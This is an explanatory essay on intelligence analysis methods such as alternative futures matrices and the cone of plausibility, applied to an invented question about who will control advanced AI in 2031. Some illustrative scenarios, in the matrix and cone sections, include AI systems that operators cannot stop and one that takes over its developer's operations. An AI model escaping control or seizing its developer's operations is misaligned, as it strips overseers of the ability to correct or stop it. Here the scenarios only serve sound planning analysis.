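# Intelligence techniques for alternative futures and their use on artificial general intelligence

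## What are structured analytic techniques, and why do intelligence agencies use them?

A structured analytic technique is a written, step-by-step procedure that makes an analyst's reasoning visible so that others can check it. American and British intelligence agencies teach a range of them. Some help analysts sort evidence about past events. Four deal with uncertain futures, and they differ mainly in where the analyst starts. In alternative futures analysis, analysts combine uncertain drivers (forces expected to shape the outcome, such as the supply of computing power) into several pictures of the future. With a cone of plausibility, they state assumptions about the drivers, work out the baseline future that follows, and change assumptions to get alternatives. In what-if analysis, they assume that an unlikely event has happened and explain how it came about. In high-impact/low-probability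 analysis, they take an event thought unlikely and examine its consequences and the paths to it.

Intelligence agencies use structured analytic techniques to study wars, coups and weapons programmes. Analysts have also applied them, or similar methods, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. It is unclear whether the techniques correct an analyst's assumptions about AGI or only present them more neatly. Judging this requires knowing what the techniques were meant to fix.

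### What an analyst produces

Intelligence analysts write judgments for decision-makers. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which serves the prime minister and the National Security Council, distinguishes analysis from assessment. Analysis is finding the pieces of a jigsaw and fitting them together, while assessment is describing the whole picture when some pieces are still missing. Analysts usually state how likely a judgment is, using a fixed vocabulary. In *Analytic Standards*, the rules that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets for all American intelligence agencies, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. In British papers it means about 55 to 75 percent, according to the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). British analysts prefer the words to the numbers because a number alone looks more precise than the evidence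 behind it.

An analytic line is the judgment that an agency or group of analysts currently holds on a question, built up over a series of papers. American analysts must state how each new paper fits or departs from earlier ones. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce describe how reviewers check this afterwards. The reviewers read everything an agency published on a subject over some period and ask whether it had a main line, whether that line changed, and whether anyone explained the change to the reader.

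*Assessing the Tradecraft of Intelligence Analysis* (2008), by Gregory Treverton and Bryan Gabbard of the research organisation RAND, distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle, such as whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2002, already has an answer, and collecting more intelligence can help find it. A mystery concerns something future and contingent, so no stolen document can settle it. Its outcome depends on decisions nobody has made yet, and the most an analyst can do is frame the question well by showing what the outcome depends on. Treverton and Gabbard also found, from interviews across the American agencies, that the vast majority of analysts' work was giving quick answers to current, tactical questions rather than addressing grand puzzles or mysteries. The analysts complained about this more often than they defended it.

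### Heuer's argument about mindset

The case for structured techniques rests largely on Richards Heuer's reading of cognitive psychology. Heuer spent 24 years in the CIA's operations directorate before moving to analysis in 1975, and he wrote most of his articles on the subject between 1978 and 1986. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects them. The National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, trace the whole family of techniques to these writings.

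His argument starts from the economist Herbert Simon's idea that the world is too complicated for the mind to handle directly, so people build a simplified model of it and reason within that model. An analyst's model is a mindset, the settled expectations through which he or she interprets new information. Because this mindset affects what the analyst notices, extra information won't reliably correct it.

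Heuer supported this with laboratory experiments. In one, experimenters flashed playing cards, some of which had red spades or black hearts. People recognised the normal cards faster and more accurately. They improved after learning about the trick cards, but never did as well with them as with normal ones. In another, people watched a blurred photograph of something familiar, such as a fire hydrant, come slowly into focus. Those who started with the blurriest version needed a sharper picture to name the object than those who started later. In a series of drawings that changes gradually from a man into a woman, viewers who start at the man's end keep seeing a man well after a newcomer would see a woman.

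Heuer thought an analyst is in the position of the person who started with the blur. The analyst has followed the topic from the beginning, gets a little news each day, and faces the strongest demand for an explanation within two or three days of an event. Once the explanation is in writing, both the analyst and the agency have a stake in keeping it. Expertise can make the problem worse. As the two Germanys moved towards reunification, generalist supervisors had to prod some of the specialists on Germany into seeing how much was changing.

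Heuer applied the experiments to intelligence work only on the condition that their results generalise to analysts. That caution seems right, since recognising a fire hydrant is very different from estimating a government's intentions. The experiments are also evidence of the problem, not evidence that any particular technique fixes it. The card experiment is a little discouraging, because the people in it knew about the trick and still had trouble. Heuer accepted that nobody can do without a mindset. His remedy was to make assumptions and reasoning explicit enough for other people to challenge, which is the purpose of the written procedures.

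Artner and colleagues list the biases that the procedures should reduce. The ones that matter most for long-range questions are these:

- **Confirmation bias** is the tendency to seek or read information in ways that support what one already believes.
- **Anchoring** is the tendency to stay close to the first important piece of information, so that later adjustments are too small.
- **Groupthink** is a group's usually unconscious preference for agreement, which discourages members from offering other views.

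### How Iraq made the techniques official

The CIA had tried much of this before the Iraq war, as agency veteran Jack Davis describes in his introduction to Heuer's book. Robert Gates, who ran CIA analysis from 1982 to 1986, sent back drafts that lacked evidence and wanted analysts to present alternative scenarios. Douglas MacEachin, who held the job from 1993 to 1996, reviewed papers the agency had already published. He concluded that roughly a third of those meant to help policymakers had no discernible argument and another third had a flawed one. He made analysts name the "drivers" of an outcome and state their "linchpin" assumptions about those drivers.

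Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British agencies judged that Saddam Hussein's government had active weapons programmes, but inspectors found no such arsenal afterwards. The WMD Commission, which investigated for the American president, called the agencies "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments. It blamed poor collection, serious errors in analysis, and a failure to make clear how much of the analysis rested on assumptions. In May 2004 the CIA's head of analysis was already promising to learn from mistakes by "employing contrarian analyses". Congress passed an intelligence reform act the same year, and according to Harvard's Belfer Center (2024), its clause on analytic integrity led to the ODNI standards, formally called Intelligence Community Directive 203.

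The directive has five general standards. Analysis must be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources, and it must meet nine further standards of tradecraft. Several of the nine seem to respond to the intelligence failures on Iraq. Analysts must separate what the intelligence shows from what they assume, state any assumption their argument depends on, and explain what would follow if it were wrong. They must also include "analysis of alternatives", which ODNI defines broadly enough to cover rival explanations of past events as well as imagined futures. Under the directive, this matters most when analysts are forecasting trends or when an improbable event would have a large impact. The directive lists no techniques, so an analyst could comply without using one. Under another of the nine standards, analysts must not avoid difficult judgments for fear of being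 wrong, which is slightly in tension with any paper that lays out four futures without choosing one.

In July 2004, a British committee under Lord Butler reported that over-reaction to earlier mistakes could turn worst-case estimates into "prevailing wisdom". The UK Government's reply, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), announced a standing team to challenge draft assessments and a new Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis to advise on methods and develop training across government. Britain therefore relied on new posts and training, whereas the United States used a statute and a written standard. American agencies used the techniques more after Iraq, though there was little testing of whether they worked.

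Structured analytic techniques gained their official standing because analysts misjudged Iraq's weapons, which were a puzzle, meaning a question that already had an answer. A procedure that would have helped there will not necessarily help with AI in the 2030s, which is a mystery because the answer depends on events that have not happened yet.

### The three families

The 2009 edition of the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, the handbook most analysts know, sorts twelve techniques into three families. Diagnostic techniques make assumptions, arguments and gaps in the information easier to see. Contrarian techniques directly challenge current thinking. The familiar example is devil's advocacy, in which an analyst builds the best possible case against a firmly held view. Analysts use imaginative thinking techniques, such as brainstorming or role-playing an adversary, to find new perspectives and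 outcomes.

What-if analysis and high-impact/low-probability analysis belong to the contrarian family. Both need an existing judgment that an event is unlikely, which they then challenge. Alternative futures analysis belongs to the imaginative family and needs no such judgment. The cone of plausibility is not one of the twelve techniques. The families are best treated as a convenient way to group the techniques. A companion volume, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), groups its techniques by stage of work instead, from stating the question to weighing hypotheses.

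Two diagnostic techniques are often used alongside the four. One is the key assumptions check, which has four steps in *A Tradecraft Primer*. Analysts write down their current judgment, list every premise it depends on, challenge each premise, and keep only those that must be true for the judgment to hold. To support the exercise, the handbook lists assumptions that failed: that Japan would avoid all-out war in 1941, that China would not cross the Yalu River in 1950, and that India would not test a nuclear weapon in 1998. However, the list was compiled in hindsight, and there is no matching list of assumptions that held.

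Heuer invented analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Analysts list all the plausible hypotheses, rate each piece of evidence against each one as consistent, inconsistent or neutral, and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. They focus on the evidence against each hypothesis because a person with a favourite theory can nearly always find something that fits it. In the CIA's worked example, analysts assess whether a cult, a terrorist group, a political movement or a criminal gang released sarin gas in Tokyo in March 1995.

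### Why AGI is a hard case

The first difficulty with AGI is that people define it differently. Some define it by breadth across intellectual tasks, some by the share of paid work a system could do, and some by how well it learns unfamiliar skills. The strongest systems of 2026 may already qualify under a loose definition, but they do not under a strict one. Two analysts who expect the same machines could therefore put the chance of AGI by 2031 at 90 percent and 20 percent (invented figures).

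AGI also has no agreed precedent. An analyst estimating the risk of a coup can count earlier coups in similar countries, but an analyst forecasting AGI has only analogies, such as nuclear weapons, electricity or the industrial revolution. The choice of analogy determines much of the forecast, and the analyst's mindset, in Heuer's sense, can strongly influence that choice.

Developers also know more than outside analysts, because they see internal test results and unreleased models, and they have commercial reasons to talk their prospects up or down. Agencies are used to subjects that hide things, but a developer can itself be unsure what its next system will be able to do. Full access to the company would therefore solve the puzzles, whose answers someone already knows, but not the mysteries, whose answers nobody knows yet. The evidence also arrives in a long run of small releases, much like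 the series of drawings in which a man gradually becomes a woman. This could mislead people who decided years ago that AGI was near as easily as those who decided it was far off.

### A practice question

One question for trying out the methods is "Who will control the most capable AI systems in December 2031?" It sets a date and avoids the dispute over what counts as AGI. "Control" here means the power to decide who may run, change or stop a system. The Defense Intelligence Agency warns analysts against questions with an assumption built in. An example would be "When will Washington take over the leading AI company?", which assumes that a takeover will happen.

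Suppose an intelligence agency judges that "a few American companies will likely still control the most capable AI systems in December 2031," and its analysts use "likely" to mean a 70 percent chance. Both the judgment and the percentage are invented for illustration.

A key assumptions check would identify premises such as: computing power stays concentrated in few hands, governments leave control with the companies, nobody steals the leading models, and the companies can still stop their own systems. If any of these fails, the analytic line is in doubt. An analyst might also have listed "AI keeps improving at its recent pace", but would remove it at the last step because the same companies could stay in front during a slowdown.

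Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is less suited to the overall question than to a puzzle within it, such as whether the leading developer has already trained a system far stronger than anything it has released. All the evidence in this matrix is invented.

| Evidence | It has a far stronger system | It has nothing much stronger | It trained one that disappointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doubled its computing power last year | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
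| It postponed a release | Consistent | Neutral | Consistent |
| Its staff rely on an unnamed internal model that outperforms every public one | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

The first row doesn't help rank the hypotheses, however impressive the news sounded, because it fits all of them. The second helps only slightly. The ranking depends on the third row, and it has no basis if that report is a rumour the company planted. Analysts can at least see this at a glance. A similar matrix for December 2031 would be of little use, because hardly anything observable in 2026 is inconsistent with any of the main outcomes five years later.

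## How does alternative futures analysis work?

When the evidence cannot rule out any of the main outcomes, analysts can describe several and work out what each would mean. In alternative futures analysis, they choose two uncertain drivers, take two possible outcomes for each, and combine them to get four possible worlds. The method comes from business planning. Pierre Wack created it at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s, according to *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007), and Peter Schwartz popularised it in a 1991 book. Bishop and his co-authors found more than two dozen techniques for developing scenarios and regretted that most practitioners didn't know there was more than one.

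The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* recommends the method when a situation is too complex, or its outcome too uncertain, for analysts to trust a single forecast. Analysts also have to be willing to give up their initial answer. A small team may need only hours or days, but a larger exercise is a multi-day workshop with outside experts and trained facilitators. The CIA therefore suggests saving it for questions that could have grave consequences.

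The handbook also encourages analysts to involve policymakers in the exercise, because the agency has found this the most effective way to make them aware of the main uncertainties. Hoffman (2018) gives another reason in *The Future Is Plural*. He argues, in the context of American defence planning, that bureaucracies tend to expect futures that suit their preferred solutions. Scenarios are a less threatening way to show officials where those solutions would fail. The risk of involving policymakers is that they steer the group towards futures in which their own policy does well.

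### The procedure, applied to the practice question

Analysts begin by interviewing experts and officials to settle the focal issue, the question the futures should answer. For AI, a defence official might care about who could use the strongest systems in a war, and a competition regulator about who profits from them. The question "Who will control the most capable AI systems in December 2031?" covers the first concern better than the second, since a company could profit from systems that a government controls. Analysts should use the interviews to identify such differences before they draw a matrix.

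Next, a group of inside and outside experts brainstorms the forces that could affect the answer. The Defense Intelligence Agency's companion primer recommends five to seven people from varied backgrounds, who each write down at least one idea before the discussion starts, because a single negative comment or gesture can silence a group. It suggests that they work in sessions of 45 to 60 minutes, suspend judgment while generating ideas, and sort the ideas into themes only afterwards.

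Suppose the group ends up with six drivers and, for simplicity, gives each two possible values. The drivers and everything that follows from them are invented for illustration.

| Driver | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| Computing supply | A few owners hold most of it | Many owners hold it |
| State control of laboratories | Companies direct them | Governments direct them |
| Secrecy of leading models | Developers keep them secret | Outsiders have copies |
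| Ability to stop the systems | Operators can stop them | Operators cannot reliably stop them |
| Pace of progress | Slow | Fast |
| American–Chinese relations | Rivalry | Cooperation |

The group now chooses, by consensus, the two drivers that are both most important and most uncertain. An important driver whose direction everyone can foresee would make a poor axis, because half of the matrix would be implausible. Because the choice requires consensus, the group is unlikely to pick a driver that worries only one participant, even if that participant is right. Suppose the members agree on computing supply and state control.

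Each driver becomes an axis, and the group gives it two endpoints. There is usually more than one way to do this. "State control" could run from companies to governments, as in the table above, or from one government to many. With the first version, crossing the axes gives these four worlds:

| | Companies direct the laboratories | Governments direct the laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| A few owners hold most computing power | Few companies | Two superpowers |
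| Many owners hold computing power | Open market | Many states |

The group then writes a story explaining how each world came about. In "Few companies", chips and power plants stay so expensive that three American firms outspend everyone else. Congress debates licensing but passes nothing, and the firms' executives still decide who may use the strongest systems. In "Two superpowers", an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down part of a power grid in 2029. The American and Chinese governments start directing their countries' leading laboratories and decide which systems run.

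The lower two worlds begin with cheaper chips and more efficient training. In "Open market", hundreds of firms build systems close to the best, so a customer turned away by one can go to another. In "Many states", the same development alarms dozens of governments, and each takes charge of the laboratories in its territory.

The group derives indicators from the stories. These are observable events that would suggest one world is becoming more likely. A rule that officials must approve large training runs would point towards "Two superpowers" or "Many states". A steep fall in the cost of matching the best model would point towards the lower row. The indicators need to be checked separately to see whether they distinguish one future from another.

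Finally, participants test policies against all four worlds. Suppose the American government is considering a law requiring inspectors to examine every leading model before release. The law could work in "Few companies", where inspectors would have only three firms to visit. In "Two superpowers", the government would be inspecting laboratories it already directs, so the country would need an independent check on the government. Inspectors could not keep up with hundreds of developers in "Open market", and in "Many states" the law would apply only to American laboratories. Policymakers might keep the law but add a measure that would help in all four worlds, such as better protection for hospitals and power grids against AI-assisted attacks.

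### What a matrix leaves out

Six drivers with two values each allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Each of the matrix's four cells fixes two drivers and leaves the other four unstated, so it contains 2⁴ = 16 futures. The "Few companies" cell includes a future in which the models are secret and their operators can switch them off, and another in which thieves have copied the models and nobody can stop them. Anyone who writes a story for the cell has to choose among the 16, often without noticing.

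Six drivers also allow 15 different pairs of axes. With secrecy and the ability to stop the systems as the axes, the worlds look quite different:

| | Operators can stop the systems | Operators cannot reliably stop the systems |
|---|---|---|
| Developers keep the models secret | Owners in charge: each developer decides what its systems do | Hidden trouble: a developer has lost control and few outsiders know |
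| Outsiders have copies | Shared power: each holder controls its own copy | Nobody in charge: copies run on many machines and no one can recall them |

Every cell of the first matrix put either companies or governments in control. "Nobody" was also a possible answer to the focal question, but it was hidden among the unstated drivers. A group that stopped there could give policymakers four different stories that all assumed people would stay in control. The second matrix also has a gap, because it doesn't show whether the owners are companies or governments.

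The strengths and weaknesses that the policy test finds in a law also depend on which two drivers the group picked. A law requiring inspection before release would be especially valuable in "Hidden trouble", because outsiders might have no other way to learn of the problem, but inspection would come too late in "Nobody in charge".

Adding a third axis helps a little. Hoffman's three axes are great-power rivalry, American economic performance and the strength of American alliances, which together give eight corners. He develops a favourable base case and three darker alternatives, leaving half of the corners without a story. A fourth axis would give 16 corners, and readers would struggle to distinguish that many worlds.

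### Methods that cover more combinations

*Using scenarios to forecast outcomes of a refugee crisis* (Wicke et al., 2019) lists several other intelligence techniques for generating scenarios. One is multiple scenarios generation, in which analysts draw a matrix for every pair of drivers, sketch a story for each cell, and select the few stories that most deserve attention. For the practice question, that means 15 matrices with 60 cells in total. At half an hour per sketch (an invented figure), the group would need 30 hours before it began selecting.

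In return, it would see both of the matrices above and 13 more, but each cell would still fix only two drivers. Suppose the real danger requires many owners of computing power, copied models, and systems that nobody can stop, all at once. Three of the 60 cells would each contain two of these conditions, but none would contain all three unless a writer happened to add the missing one.

The cross-impact matrix is an aid that takes less work. In *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer and Pherson recommend using it after a brainstorm. The group goes through every pair of drivers and discusses how one affects the other. This doesn't produce scenarios, but it can reveal that two proposed axes nearly always move together, which would leave two of the four cells almost empty.

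In morphological analysis, analysts list every combination that takes one value from each driver, then remove those containing two values that could not occur together. Suppose the group decides that developers could not keep their models secret if many owners held computing power, because rivals would soon rediscover the methods. That removes 16 of the 64 combinations. Suppose it also decides that slow progress is incompatible with systems that operators cannot stop. That rules out 16 combinations too, but four were already removed, so 64 − 16 − 16 + 4 = 36 remain.

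The second decision is dubious, because a system could escape its operators' control during a slow period. If so, the group has deleted 12 more possible futures through one bad judgment. Filtering makes the list manageable, but it can also remove the surprises the exercise was supposed to find. Checking pairs can also miss inconsistencies among three or more elements. For example, a government might be able to afford any two of three programmes but not all three.

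Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used a version of morphological analysis on advanced AI. They had 14 drivers, four with four values and ten with three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. That is too many to read as separate stories, so they worked with pairs of values. After they removed redundant and inconsistent pairs, 1,120 remained. A clustering algorithm sorted these into groups, from which they wrote four futures. Researchers choose how many groups this kind of algorithm makes. An ordinary matrix also produces four stories, but each of these described many more drivers.

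Kilian and colleagues collected 79 surveys on how likely the values were and 42 on how much impact they would have. They thought the impact questions drew fewer answers because those questions required more speculation. Heuer and Pherson's handbook leaves out any technique that usually needs a major project by an outside expert or company, and a study this large probably comes close to being such a project.

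Computers can do some of the selection. *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* describes a method that looks for the smallest set of highly consistent combinations in which every value of every driver appears at least once. For the practice question, two futures would be enough, one with all the first values and the other with all the second values. Such a small set is easy to read but leaves out nearly all the combinations. RAND's *Enhancing Strategic Planning with Massive Scenario Generation* (2007) instead uses computation to explore a very large number of scenarios. RAND judged its approaches partly by whether they could work without a good model at the start. This matters for AGI because there is no well-tested model of how its drivers interact.

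### The dispute over probabilities

The CIA's procedure doesn't include a step for estimating how likely each world is. Scenario writers have long disagreed about whether to do so. Bishop and colleagues describe an "intuitive logics" school, which uses the Shell matrix, and a quantitative school that grew out of work by Olaf Helmer and Ted Gordon. According to Wicke and colleagues, intelligence agencies typically use the intuitive approach.

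Some people leave probabilities out because they worry that readers will prepare only for the most likely future. Hoffman points to the American defence guidance of 2012, which assumed a benign Russia and an unassertive China. He thinks scenarios might have led to a better-informed choice. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise planners to concentrate on futures that are plausible, consequential and hard to handle instead of debating precise probabilities. Governments plan for a war over Taiwan even if they think one is unlikely, and Sarma and colleagues want them to treat AGI the same way. Any precise figure would also be hard to defend because AGI has no agreed precedent.

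However, governments cannot prepare equally for everything. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) reports on a proposal to combine scenarios with probabilities, partly so that leaders can decide what to prepare for first. The defence analyst Fitzsimmons, whom Hoffman quotes and disagrees with, wrote that "speculation must resolve to choice or else there will be no strategy." The 2012 guidance can also support the use of probabilities. If planners had put, say, a 30 percent chance on a hostile Russia, they would have had a reason to hedge.

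Another argument for numbers is that they let people check results. According to the National Academies, forecasting researcher Barbara Mellers believes agencies cannot judge new analytic tools without a numerical measure of accuracy. Perry World House (2022), a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, recommends using explicit percentages and including probabilities in agencies' guidelines for analysts. Four stories without probabilities are very hard to score because almost any outcome will resemble one of them.

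Leaving numbers out can also mislead readers. The agency in the practice question already gives a 70 percent chance to its analytic line, which fits the "Few companies" world. A policymaker who sees four boxes of equal size might reasonably assume that each world has a 25 percent chance.

The probability of a future world includes every route to it, but a percentage printed beside a story could easily make readers think it applies to that particular chain of events. For example, if "Two superpowers" has a 12 percent chance (an invented figure), the story in which a cyberattack leads to a takeover in 2029 must be less likely than that, because it is only one route to that world.

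Careless arithmetic is another danger. Kilian and colleagues report a likelihood of 0.51 for AGI-level capability and 0.55 for a takeoff in which governments and companies compete to develop advanced AI, then average the two to get 0.53 for the pair. The probability that both happen cannot exceed 0.51, the probability of the less likely one, and if the two were independent it would be 0.51 × 0.55, or about 0.28. The figures work better as ratings than as probabilities. The survey's likelihoods for advanced AI arriving within 20 years, in 20 to 40 years, or later add up to 1.51, while probabilities for these periods could add up to at most 1.

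Some recent proposals combine scenarios with forecasting. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, present forecasting as a supplement to scenario planning and other structured techniques. Analysts can break a scenario into questions whose answers people can later check, such as "Will Congress pass a licensing law for advanced AI by the end of 2028?", and ask forecasters for a percentage on each question rather than on the whole scenario.

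Sarma and colleagues favour conditional forecasts, which estimate an outcome separately for different choices. They point out that a policymaker who is told only that an outcome has a 20 percent chance learns little about whether a particular action would change that chance. Suppose forecasters give the licensing law a 20 percent chance of passing, and give a few American companies a 50 percent chance of keeping control if it passes and a 75 percent chance if it does not. The companies' overall chance is then (0.20 × 0.50) + (0.80 × 0.75) = 0.70, which matches the agency's invented 70 percent.

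The policymaker now has a more useful number, but the law may not be causing the 25-point gap. Congress might pass the law only after a disaster that was already pushing the government to take control. To estimate the law's own effect, the analysts would have to compare otherwise similar futures, which would require stating the drivers that a two-axis matrix leaves out.

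## What is a cone of plausibility, and what falls outside it?

A cone of plausibility is a picture of the baseline future and its alternatives. Analysts draw it using every driver on their list, including those that a two-axis matrix leaves out. The cone is narrow at the present, where people know most, and widens over time as more futures become possible. Futures that the analysts consider implausible lie outside it.

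Two American Army officers, Stephen Rutz and Robert McEldowney, had the idea of a cone of plausibility in about November 1986. The Army was planning where to station its forces over the following decades and wanted descriptions of the world in 2020. Charles Taylor, a futurist at the Army War College, developed the officers' idea and published it in *Alternative World Scenarios for Strategic Planning* (1988).

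### Taylor's cone

Taylor's *Creating Strategic Visions* (1990) describes a War College course in which each student picked a current trend, researched it over several weeks, and projected its consequences step by step 15 years into the future. Analysts can also trace a trend back to its origin, which Taylor regarded as another test of whether the story made sense.

A "focus plane" is a slice across the cone at a chosen year. The Army study had two, at 2005 and 2020. In Taylor's general diagram, four lines run up to the planes, each with a different dominant theme: technological, political, economic or sociological. The dominant theme influences how the weaker trends develop, so each line ends in a different world.

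For the Army, Taylor wrote four worlds: an isolationist United States, a United States that polices the world, a world of nationalism and trade wars, and a milder version of the Cold War. The planners' notional figures for the active Army range from 225,000 soldiers in one world to 850,000 in another, but the worlds cover fewer possibilities than this variety suggests. Taylor's *Alternative World Scenarios for a New Order of Nations* (1993), a revised edition, shows that he built them from four driver statements with two versions each, and used only four of the 16 possible combinations. American towns welcome military bases in only one of the four worlds, which is also the only one where industry could support a large mobilisation. None of the worlds combines welcoming towns with weak industry.

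Taylor thought the cone made scenarios more credible, because readers could follow each one from the present to 2020, but he didn't think it made forecasts more accurate. A group of Harvard scholars reviewed the Army's scenarios in October 1987 and found them plausible in outline. On the War College course, the students voted for the best essays, since Taylor saw no standard for grading a vision of the world 15 or 20 years away. In both cases, "plausible" meant that well-informed people found the story believable at the time.

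### The Soviet Union in 2020

Taylor placed "wild cards" outside the cone. These were disruptive events he considered essentially unpredictable. His 1988 and 1990 diagrams list the same four: a major war, a major natural disaster, a worldwide depression, and "USSR becomes a democracy". By 1990 Taylor was using the fall of the Berlin Wall and the "democratization of the Soviet bloc" as examples of change that had forced American leaders to rethink their strategy, but he still placed a democratic Soviet Union outside the cone, 14 months before the country dissolved.

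All four of the 1988 worlds had the same background, in which the Soviet Union still existed in 2020 and there were nuclear power plants in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia. Comparing the worlds wouldn't have helped planners notice these assumptions, because all four shared them. The Harvard reviewers rightly praised the scenarios for challenging common assumptions about the Army's future structure, but none of the scenarios challenged the assumption that the Soviet Union would survive.

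Taylor was partly right. The 1988 background described a Soviet Union in decline, turning inward for economic reasons, and he later counted this among the changes he had anticipated. His wild card, that the Soviet Union would become a democracy, was not quite what happened, since a country can become a democracy without breaking apart. Neither the cone nor the list of events outside it included the country's dissolution.

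Taylor named the wild cards but did not develop them into scenarios. His original rules excluded disruptive events because they would make scenarios useless for long-range planning. If a wild card did "penetrate the cone", planners would have to suspend their scenarios until they could establish a new baseline. This approach is reasonable for planning projects such as barracks, but it means that planners prepare least for the events that would most upset their plans. In the 1993 edition, Taylor made the rule optional, changed the "Muted Bipolar World" to the "Muted Multipolar World", and advised updating scenarios at least every five years.

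### The British procedure

British analysts use the cone as a procedure for varying assumptions. Defence Intelligence and the Joint Intelligence Organisation wrote the guidance note that police analysts also use, according to the College of Policing's *Intelligence management references* (2013). The College is the professional body for police in England and Wales. Its public guidance explains what the technique is for and leaves the instructions to a guide that only registered police and government users can open. As commonly taught, there are five steps:

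1. List the drivers. The College of Policing's *Analytical techniques* (2013) recommends a structured brainstorm for this.
2. State one assumption about how each driver will behave over the period.
3. Write the baseline scenario, which follows if every assumption holds.
4. Change one or two assumptions and work out what follows. Each set of changes gives a plausible alternative.
5. Break an assumption outright to get a wild card.

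The fifth step improves on just naming wild cards and leaving them outside the cone, because it requires someone to write the story. However, Taylor's wild cards could come from anywhere, while a British wild card starts from an assumption already on the list, so the method misses wild cards that depend on a driver nobody thought of.

Taylor wanted a futurist to write the scenarios because planners who wrote their own often produced worlds that suited their policies. The College of Policing's *Intelligence management authorised professional practice* (2025) allows an analyst to do the exercise alone and recommends the cone as a framework for producing a paper quickly. But an analyst working alone chooses the drivers and assumptions and also judges what is plausible. A key assumptions check on the baseline would help. The College notes that some assumptions turn out to be "key uncertainties",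 and those are most worth changing in the fourth step.

### The practice question in a cone

The six drivers from the matrix exercise can also produce a cone for the question "Who will control the most capable AI systems in December 2031?" Everything in this table is invented for illustration.

| Driver | Baseline assumption | Changed assumption | Broken assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing supply | A few owners hold most of it | Many owners hold it | A war destroys most advanced chip factories |
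| State control of laboratories | Companies direct them | Governments direct them | Governments close them |
| Secrecy of leading models | Developers keep them secret | Outsiders have copies | Every leading model leaks in the same week |
| Ability to stop the systems | Operators can stop them | Operators cannot reliably stop them | A system takes over its developer's operations |
| Pace of progress | Fast | Slow | A new method makes existing models obsolete within days |
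| American–Chinese relations | Rivalry | Cooperation | The two countries go to war |

In the baseline, three American companies own most of the computing power and keep improving their models. They keep the models secret and can switch them off. Washington and Beijing compete but leave the companies in charge. This fits the agency's analytic line that a few American companies will likely still have control.

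For one alternative, the analysts change their assumptions about secrecy and American–Chinese relations. Thieves copy a leading model and sell it, and the two governments are frightened enough to hunt for the copies together. The companies still own the best computers, but they share control with whoever bought the model. For a wild card, the analysts break the first assumption. A war destroys most of the factories that make advanced chips, so hardly anyone can expand. Control in 2031 depends largely on who already owned working data centres when the war began.

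Each of the six assumptions can hold or change, so there are again 64 futures. One is the baseline, and the other 63 depart from it. Changing one assumption gives 6 alternatives and changing two gives 15, for a total of 21. The other 42 departures need three or more changes, so the procedure doesn't produce them. Wild cards are outside the 64 futures, because they give a broken assumption a value that none of those futures include.

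Each of the 21 alternatives specifies all six drivers, unlike a cell in a matrix. But the cone still leaves out the danger that was missing from the matrices, which combines many owners, copied models and systems that nobody can stop. That combination requires three drivers to change, more than any of the alternatives includes.

How much the cone leaves out depends on how likely its assumptions are to hold. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six assumptions has a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the others. The baseline then has a probability of 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. The futures in which one assumption fails add 35 percent, and those in which two fail add 10 percent, so the baseline and the 21 alternatives together cover about 98 percent. If each assumption has only a 70 percent chance of holding, the baseline falls to 12 percent and the total coverage to 74 percent,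 which leaves about a quarter of the probability in futures that no one has examined.

Treating the assumptions as independent also probably overstates how much the scenarios cover. The theft of a leading model would put copies in outsiders' hands, and it might also lead governments to take over the laboratories and cooperate with one another, so one event could cause three changes. If such an event had a 10 percent chance, the baseline and the 21 alternatives could cover at most 90 percent of the probability, however solid the assumptions otherwise were. A sensible correction would be to count causes instead of assumptions, so that one theft with three effects counts as a single change.

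### Where AGI sits

The practice question does not use the term AGI, but the analysts still have to decide how to treat the possibility that AGI arrives before December 2031, because its arrival would affect what the "most capable AI systems" can do. In this cone, that decision is part of the assumption about pace. The analysts can treat AGI as part of the baseline, as a plausible alternative or as a wild card.

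| Place of AGI | Baseline assumption about pace | Alternatives that contain AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the baseline | Progress reaches AGI by 2031 | 15 of 21 |
| A plausible alternative | Progress falls short of AGI | 6 of 21 |
| A wild card | Progress falls short of AGI | None |

If the baseline includes AGI, only the alternatives that change the assumption about pace lack it. These are one of the single changes and five of the double changes, which leaves 15 alternatives with AGI. Most of the exercise is then about who controls AGI. For example, governments control it in one alternative, while in another nobody can reliably stop stolen copies.

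If AGI is an alternative, it uses up one of the two permitted changes. The analysts can look at AGI alone or with one other change, which makes six futures. They can no longer look at AGI with stolen copies that nobody can stop, because moving the starting point has put that future three changes away instead of two.

As a wild card, AGI appears in none of the 21 alternatives, only in one story at the end. That story probably leaves the other five assumptions unchanged, so a few companies own AGI and can switch it off. A policymaker could easily conclude that AGI is a remote possibility and that the companies would have it under control if it came.

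Analysts who define AGI differently could produce all three versions from the same evidence, even if they expect the same machines in 2031. A paper that uses a cone should at least state its definition of AGI and its assumption about pace, whether or not AGI is still unlikely. Running the exercise once with AGI in the baseline and once without it would show the reader how many of the conclusions depend on that choice.

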